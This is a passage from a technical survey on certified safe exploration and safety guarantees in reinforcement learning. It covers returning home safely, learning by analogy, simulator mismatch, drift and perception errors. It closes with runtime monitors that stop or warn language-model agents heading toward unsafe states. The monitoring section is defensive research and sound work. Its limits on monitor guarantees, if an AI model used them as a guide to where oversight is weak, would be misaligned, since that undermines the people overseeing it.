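A small slack can slow safe learning, whatever planning method the robot uses. Suppose the limit is 5% and the only familiar route has a crash probability of 4.99%. The robot might crash every time it takes an unfamiliar route, so to stay safe it can try that route on only about 1 in 9,500 trips. If the route is in fact harmless and more rewarding, the robot loses reward on almost every trip until it finds out. Mazumdar and colleagues conclude that entropy removes the harmful effect of a small slack, but this cannot be true for every number of trips. The last bound in the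 table can therefore apply only after a number of trips that depends on the slack.

The simulation doesn't test this case because its slack is large, with a limit of 0.5 and a baseline risk of about 0.1. It has five states and two actions. Both algorithms stayed below the limit throughout, and the version with entropy had lower and much steadier regret. Giving the learner the states that border the unsafe one lowered regret further, because the baseline had to be cautious only in those states.

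### Exploring only where the agent can return

In most physical systems, some mistakes are permanent. A crashed helicopter, for example, cannot take off again. Standard exploration methods nevertheless rely on the assumption that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, instead base their definition of safety on how a beginner learns to fly a model helicopter, keeping it low enough to land at any moment.

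The agent starts from a home state and has a *belief*, a probability distribution over possible models. An exploration policy is safe if, when someone recalls the agent at a random time, a return policy would bring it home with at least a chosen probability. If a crash makes return impossible, a return probability of at least 95% means the agent has at most a 5% chance of crashing before it gets home. If the belief is right, this limit accounts for both the randomness of the environment and the agent's uncertainty about it.

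Moldovan and Abbeel explain why three simpler definitions fail:

- **A list of safe states and actions.** An action may be harmless once and dangerous when repeated, so safety depends on the whole policy.
- **A way home in every plausible model.** If the way back is on the left in one model and on the right in another, a way home certainly exists, but the agent doesn't know which one to take.
- **A way home in the average model.** Suppose a door either always opens or never does, with equal probability. In the average model, it opens half of the time, so an agent that keeps trying will get through. In reality, the agent has a 50% chance of being locked out for good.

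Deciding whether any safe exploration policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that a planner can check efficiently. They plan with the average model but subtract a penalty for uncertainty each time the agent acts. The penalty is the sum, over possible next states, of the average amount by which the true probability falls short of its mean. If the chance of success is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, success and failure each add 0.05, for a total penalty of 0.1. The planner first finds the best return policy and then the best exploration policy that meets the safety condition. Any policy that meets this condition is safe under the belief, but the planner may reject other safe policies. The method could explore grids of up to 50 × 100 cells.

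The belief has to connect different states. If the agent can learn about a slope only by driving on it, it cannot know beforehand whether it will get back up. It needs to infer this from similar slopes it has already tried.

### Learning from similar situations

*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) presents an algorithm that learns about potentially dangerous actions by trying similar safe ones, as a tightrope walker might practise on a rope just above the ground before crossing between two towers. The agent knows which actions are immediately dangerous and has an initial set of safe state-action pairs among which it can move freely. It also has a function that matches the outcomes of one action with those of another, and a number Δ that limits the total difference between their probabilities. If the two ropes are identical, the function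 matches "one metre further along the practice rope" with "one metre further along the high rope", and Δ is 0.

The agent plans an optimistic route to its goal but follows it only once it has established that the route cannot lead to danger. Until then, it looks for safe actions similar to the uncertain ones and samples those. This way it gathers information that matters for the goal instead of exploring everything.

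Roderick and colleagues require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. This is much stricter than a limit on each trip. The agent may use only actions that keep it in a region where it can always avoid danger and return to the initial set with certainty. In the two-route example, no such region exists, because even the slow route can end in a crash.

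Ruling out danger completely also depends on the smallest non-zero transition probability, as it does when the support is unknown. Inexact analogies can make it impossible to rule out danger. If Δ = 0.04 and the smallest possible non-zero probability is 0.01, the probability of a fall on the high rope could be 0.02 even if falls never happened on the practice rope, so practice alone cannot rule out a fall.

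*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) also starts from points known to be safe, and tests its method on a rover exploring an unknown map. The method applies to deterministic MDPs, where each action has a single outcome. Roderick and colleagues point out that random outcomes make the problem considerably harder.

Bossens and Bishop (2022), in *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E4)*, combine returning to known states with robust planning. Their algorithm uses separate policies for collecting reward in well-known states, discovering new states and escaping from unknown ones. It plans each policy against the worst constrained MDP consistent with the data. They prove that the algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time while meeting the constraints throughout learning. But if the robot has never visited a room, the data don't rule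 out that every action there causes a crash, so the planner needs some prior limit on what can happen before it can send the robot in.

### What the learner has to know beforehand

No method can use data it has not yet collected to guarantee that its first step is safe. In a completely unknown environment, any action may lead to a crash, and the agent has no reason to prefer one over another. Roderick and colleagues make this point to justify their initial safe set, and each of the other methods also starts with some knowledge.

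| Approach | Required in advance | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Safe policy improvement | Log of past decisions and the policy behind it | New policy is not much worse than the old one |
| DOPE | Policy with a known expected cost below the limit | Expected cost within the limit on every trip |
| pSRL and ER-pSRL | One low-risk action in each state next to danger, and a maximum trip length | Probability of entering an unsafe state within the limit on every trip |
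| Moldovan and Abbeel | Home state and a belief that connects different states | High probability of being able to return |
| Roderick and colleagues | Safe region and a measure of similarity | No dangerous action at any time |
| E4 | Limits on what can happen in unknown states | Constraints met throughout learning |

This knowledge often comes from earlier trips that had no safety guarantee. For example, before the slow route can serve as a baseline, someone has to drive it 59 times without a crash to show with 95% confidence that it meets the 5% limit. An engineer can reduce the harm from a crash on these trips by driving slowly, with a safety driver or on a closed track, but the results apply to normal operation only if the crash probability is the same under both conditions.

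## When does a certificate stop holding?

The error probability δ covers only one way for a certificate to be wrong, which is an unlucky sample. It does not cover false assumptions about the system, such as a minimum transition probability that is too high. Every certificate so far also depends on four other assumptions:

- the samples come from the system in which the agent will operate;
- the transition probabilities stay the same;
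- the state contains everything that affects what happens next;
- the agent observes the state correctly.

If one of these is false, more data can make the intervals narrower without making them correct.

### Samples from an inaccurate simulator

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build their shield from samples of the same unknown MDP that the agent then acts in. If the samples come from a simulator instead, the certificate applies only to the simulator.

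Suppose a simulator gives the two routes their usual crash probabilities of 0.06 and 0.01, but the real floor is more slippery and the fast route's true crash probability is 0.075. The table shows the robust plans from the earlier example, assuming the crash frequencies in the simulated samples exactly equal the simulator's probabilities.

| Simulated samples per route | Interval for the fast route | Share of fast trips | Real crash probability |
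|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.044 to 0.079 | 51% | 4.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.055 to 0.066 | 71% | 5.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.058 to 0.062 | 77% | 6.0% |

With 1,000 samples, the interval is wide enough to include the true value, and the plan stays within the 5% limit. The intervals from larger samples exclude the true value and lead to unsafe plans, although the stated confidence is still 95%.

If the real crash rates are at most 0.02 higher than the simulated ones, the engineer can restore the guarantee by adding a margin of 0.02 to both upper bounds. With 100,000 samples, the robot could then take the fast route on 38% of trips. The engineer has to base the margin on real-world evidence, because simulated data does not measure how far the simulator is from reality.

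Another option is to test the finished policy in the real environment. The policy with 77% fast trips would complete 59 real trips without a crash only about 2.6% of the time, so this test would usually catch the error, but it exposes the robot to real crashes.

### Probabilities that drift

Floors wear down and weather changes, so even samples from the real system can become outdated. Ornik and Topcu (2021), in *Learning and Planning for Time-Varying MDPs Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, assume that no transition probability changes by more than a known amount ε per time step. They estimate a separate probability for each time and choose the values that make the observed path most likely:

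maximise the product of P̂(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, t) over all observed steps

subject to |P̂(s, a, s', t + 1) − P̂(s, a, s', t)| ≤ ε

The next-state probabilities must also add up to 1 at each time. With ε = 0, the estimate is the observed frequency. Without a limit on change, the estimate would give every observed outcome a probability of 1 when it occurred, and the data would provide no information about the next step.

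The limit also determines how quickly old samples become uninformative. Suppose an action succeeds once, then causes a crash when it is tried again k steps later, and there are no other data. The ordinary estimate of the crash probability is 0.5. The new method's estimate at the time of the crash is (1 + kε)/2, up to a maximum of 1. With ε = 0.01, this is 0.55 after 10 steps, 0.75 after 50 and 1 after 100. After 100 steps, the crash probability could have risen from 0 to 1, so the earlier success no longer affects the estimate.

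Ornik and Topcu proved that if an outcome becomes certain and remains so, their estimate is exactly right once the agent tries the action at least 1/ε steps after the change. Ordinary counting adapts much more slowly. After 100 trials before the change, it can take another 1,900 to bring the error down to 0.05.

The method was tested on a patrol task in which opposite movement actions gradually swapped their effects over 100 steps. In two further tests, the effects changed faster than the assumed limit of 0.01 per step.

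| Change in the environment | Average error, new method | Average error, ordinary counting |
|---|---|---|
| As fast as assumed | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Twice as fast as assumed | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Sudden swap | 0.10 | 0.16 |

The new method did better even when its assumption was false. But it produces a point estimate, which cannot certify that a safety limit holds, and the researchers did not test a safety limit.

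A certificate would need an interval that allows for both chance and drift. If the last n samples came from consecutive steps, their average true probability can differ from the current one by about nε/2. Adding this to Hoeffding's half-width gives

√(ln(2/τ) / (2n)) + nε/2

Using more past trips reduces sampling error but increases the error from drift, because the crash rate may have changed since the older trips. Suppose the rate can change by at most one percentage point in 10,000 trips, so ε is 0.000001 per trip. The 95% confidence interval is then narrowest when it uses only the last 12,000 trips, with a half-width of about 0.018.

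A certificate also gets out of date after sampling ends. In the original two-route example, the plan from 100,000 samples has a true crash probability of 4.85%. If both routes became more dangerous at this rate, that probability would exceed the 5% limit after about 1,500 trips.

### A different environment on each run

Conditions can also vary from one run to the next, as when a drone meets different winds each day. A certificate from one day's data then does not cover the next day. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, certify a policy for new environments drawn from the same distribution as the sampled ones.

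One method trains the policy on one group of environments and tests it on another. In each test environment, it collects trajectories, learns an interval MDP and calculates the policy's worst-case performance. The lowest of these values is the certified performance. With probability at least 1 − η, the chance that the policy does worse than this in a new environment is at most r.

If the N test environments were fully known, r would follow from the same calculation as for trials without a crash:

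(1 − r)ᴺ = η

If the 300 environments were fully known, r would be 1.5% at η = 0.01. But each is known only through an interval MDP with an error probability of γ = 0.0001, so the chance that at least one of the 300 is wrong can be as high as 3%. This exceeds the total allowed error of 1%.

Schnitzer and colleagues solve this by allowing a few of the performance bounds to be wrong and increasing r to compensate. The probability of two or more wrong bounds is only about 0.0004. If the calculation allows for one wrong bound, r is the solution of

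(1 − r)³⁰⁰ + 300r(1 − r)²⁹⁹ = 0.01 − 0.0004

This gives about 2.2%. The researchers report a slightly more cautious value of 2.7%.

In the drone example, which has 4,096 states, the certified probability of reaching the target without a collision was 0.71. The policy's true performance in the worst test environment was 0.711. In 1,000 new environments, the policy performed below 0.71 in only 0.3% of them.

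The guarantee does not limit how badly the policy performs in the remaining environments. With a certified crash probability of 5% and r = 2.7%, the policy's average crash probability over all environments could be as high as 7.6%. Collecting more trajectories in the same environments does little to reduce r. Lowering it to 0.1% would take at least 4,603 environments, even if each were fully known. The guarantee also applies only to new environments from the same distribution as the sampled ones, so test flights in summer do not certify the drone for winter.

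### Errors in perception

A robot can follow a certified policy and still choose the wrong action if its camera mistakes a blocked corridor for a clear one. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) assumes that the transition probabilities are known but the perception error rates are not. The method uses labelled data to compute Clopper-Pearson intervals for the probability of each perception output in each true state. A union bound ensures that all the intervals hold at once with a chosen confidence.

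The agent tracks its belief, a probability distribution over the possible true states. Because the error rates are uncertain, several beliefs may fit the same observations. The shield allows an action only if it is acceptable with probability at least β under every one of these beliefs.

For example, suppose a corridor is clear with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. A detector reports "clear" with probability 0.7 to 0.9 if the corridor is clear and 0.2 to 0.4 if it is blocked. After a "clear" report, the lowest plausible probability that the corridor is clear is

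0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54

With β = 0.5, the robot may enter. With β = 0.6, it may not.

If an acceptable action keeps the system safe for one step with probability at least g, the shield keeps it safe for H steps with probability at least (βg)ᴴ. This bound holds with the chosen confidence over the labelled data. The experiments used g = 1. The table shows results for β = 0.95, with 200 runs per task and error rates drawn at random from the intervals.

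| Task | Steps | Certified safety | Runs without a failure | Runs that got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing | 20 | 36% | 66% | 26.5% |
| Obstacle avoidance | 25 | 28% | 94% | 81% |

A run gets stuck when the shield blocks every action. The certified values are low because the proof multiplies the worst-case risk over all steps. Certifying a failure probability of at most 5% over 20 steps would require a β of about 0.997, but the highest β in the experiments was 0.95.

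The certificate still holds if the agent changes its policy, because each state has its own error rates. It does not cover fog that raises those rates above their intervals. As with the simulator, more labelled data narrows the intervals, so a smaller rise in the error rates is enough to exceed them.

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses learned probability intervals to warn of danger when the true state is hidden. Its monitor calculates the highest plausible probability of a violation within the next few steps. This calculation is guaranteed to be cautious only if the true system lies within the intervals. The intervals come from a version of the linearly updating intervals method, which does not guarantee that they contain the true system when the data set is finite.

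### A state that leaves something out

Even with perfect perception, a certificate can fail if the state omits something relevant. Suppose a robot crashes at a sharp turn with probability 1% if it arrives slowly and 10% if it arrives fast, but the state records only its position. If it arrives slowly in 90% of the samples, the observed crash rate will be about 1.9%. With 10,000 samples, the upper bound on the crash probability will be about 2.2%. A new policy that always arrives fast will crash with probability 10%, far above this bound.

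Adding speed to the state solves the problem, although the planner then needs samples for each speed. It is harder to know what the state should contain for a language-model agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out a task over many steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites experiments in which earlier wrong outputs in a model's history reduced its later accuracy.

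In an illustrative model from *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an error enters a run with probability 0.03 per step, and a run that contains an error fails with probability 0.05 per step. A monitor whose state does not record whether an error is present would assign the same risk to runs with and without one.

*Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) warns that ignoring dependence between tasks can make reliability estimates overconfident, because failures may cluster in time. In the extreme case where all tasks in a session have the same outcome, 59 successful tasks from one session count as a single sample.

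### Markov models of language-model agents

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt et al., 2025) fits a Markov chain to records of an agent's past runs to predict unsafe states. A Markov chain is an MDP without a choice of actions, which is suitable here because the model includes the agent's behaviour. Experts define the states with yes-or-no conditions. For a household agent, these could be whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether it has been away for too long. Each combination of answers is one state, and the experts mark some as unsafe.

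The method estimates transition probabilities by counting, with smoothing for transitions that the experts consider possible. During a run, it calculates the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. If this probability falls below a threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The table shows results for household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

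| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warning, threshold 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop, threshold 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |

The method also has a PAC guarantee that limits the difference between the estimated and true probabilities of staying safe. The household models would need between 530 and 100,000 recorded runs for an accuracy of 0.1 at 95% confidence. The experiments used 30 per task, so the results show that the monitor can be useful but do not certify its predictions. The learning algorithm also checks its stopping condition after every run without dividing δ among the checks, so it has the repeated-checking problem described earlier.

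Even with enough data, the guarantee covers only estimation error. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that it does not apply if the chosen conditions leave out relevant history. Warnings are a further difficulty because they are meant to change the agent's behaviour, and the chain describes how the agent behaved without them.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents a way to check whether a Markov chain fits an agent's records. The chain predicts whether and when a run will succeed, not whether it will become unsafe. The method groups similar steps into states automatically, without relying on experts. It then tests whether the previous state helps predict the next one when the current state is known. It also compares the predicted and observed times to success.

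The researchers fitted the chain to half of the data in each of seven controlled sets of records and tested it on the rest. The predicted probability of success within a given number of steps was off by at most 0.053. They have not yet tested the method on raw records from SWE-bench and τ-bench, two standard benchmarks for agents. The memory test also looks back only one extra step, so it could miss the effect of a mistake the agent made much earlier.
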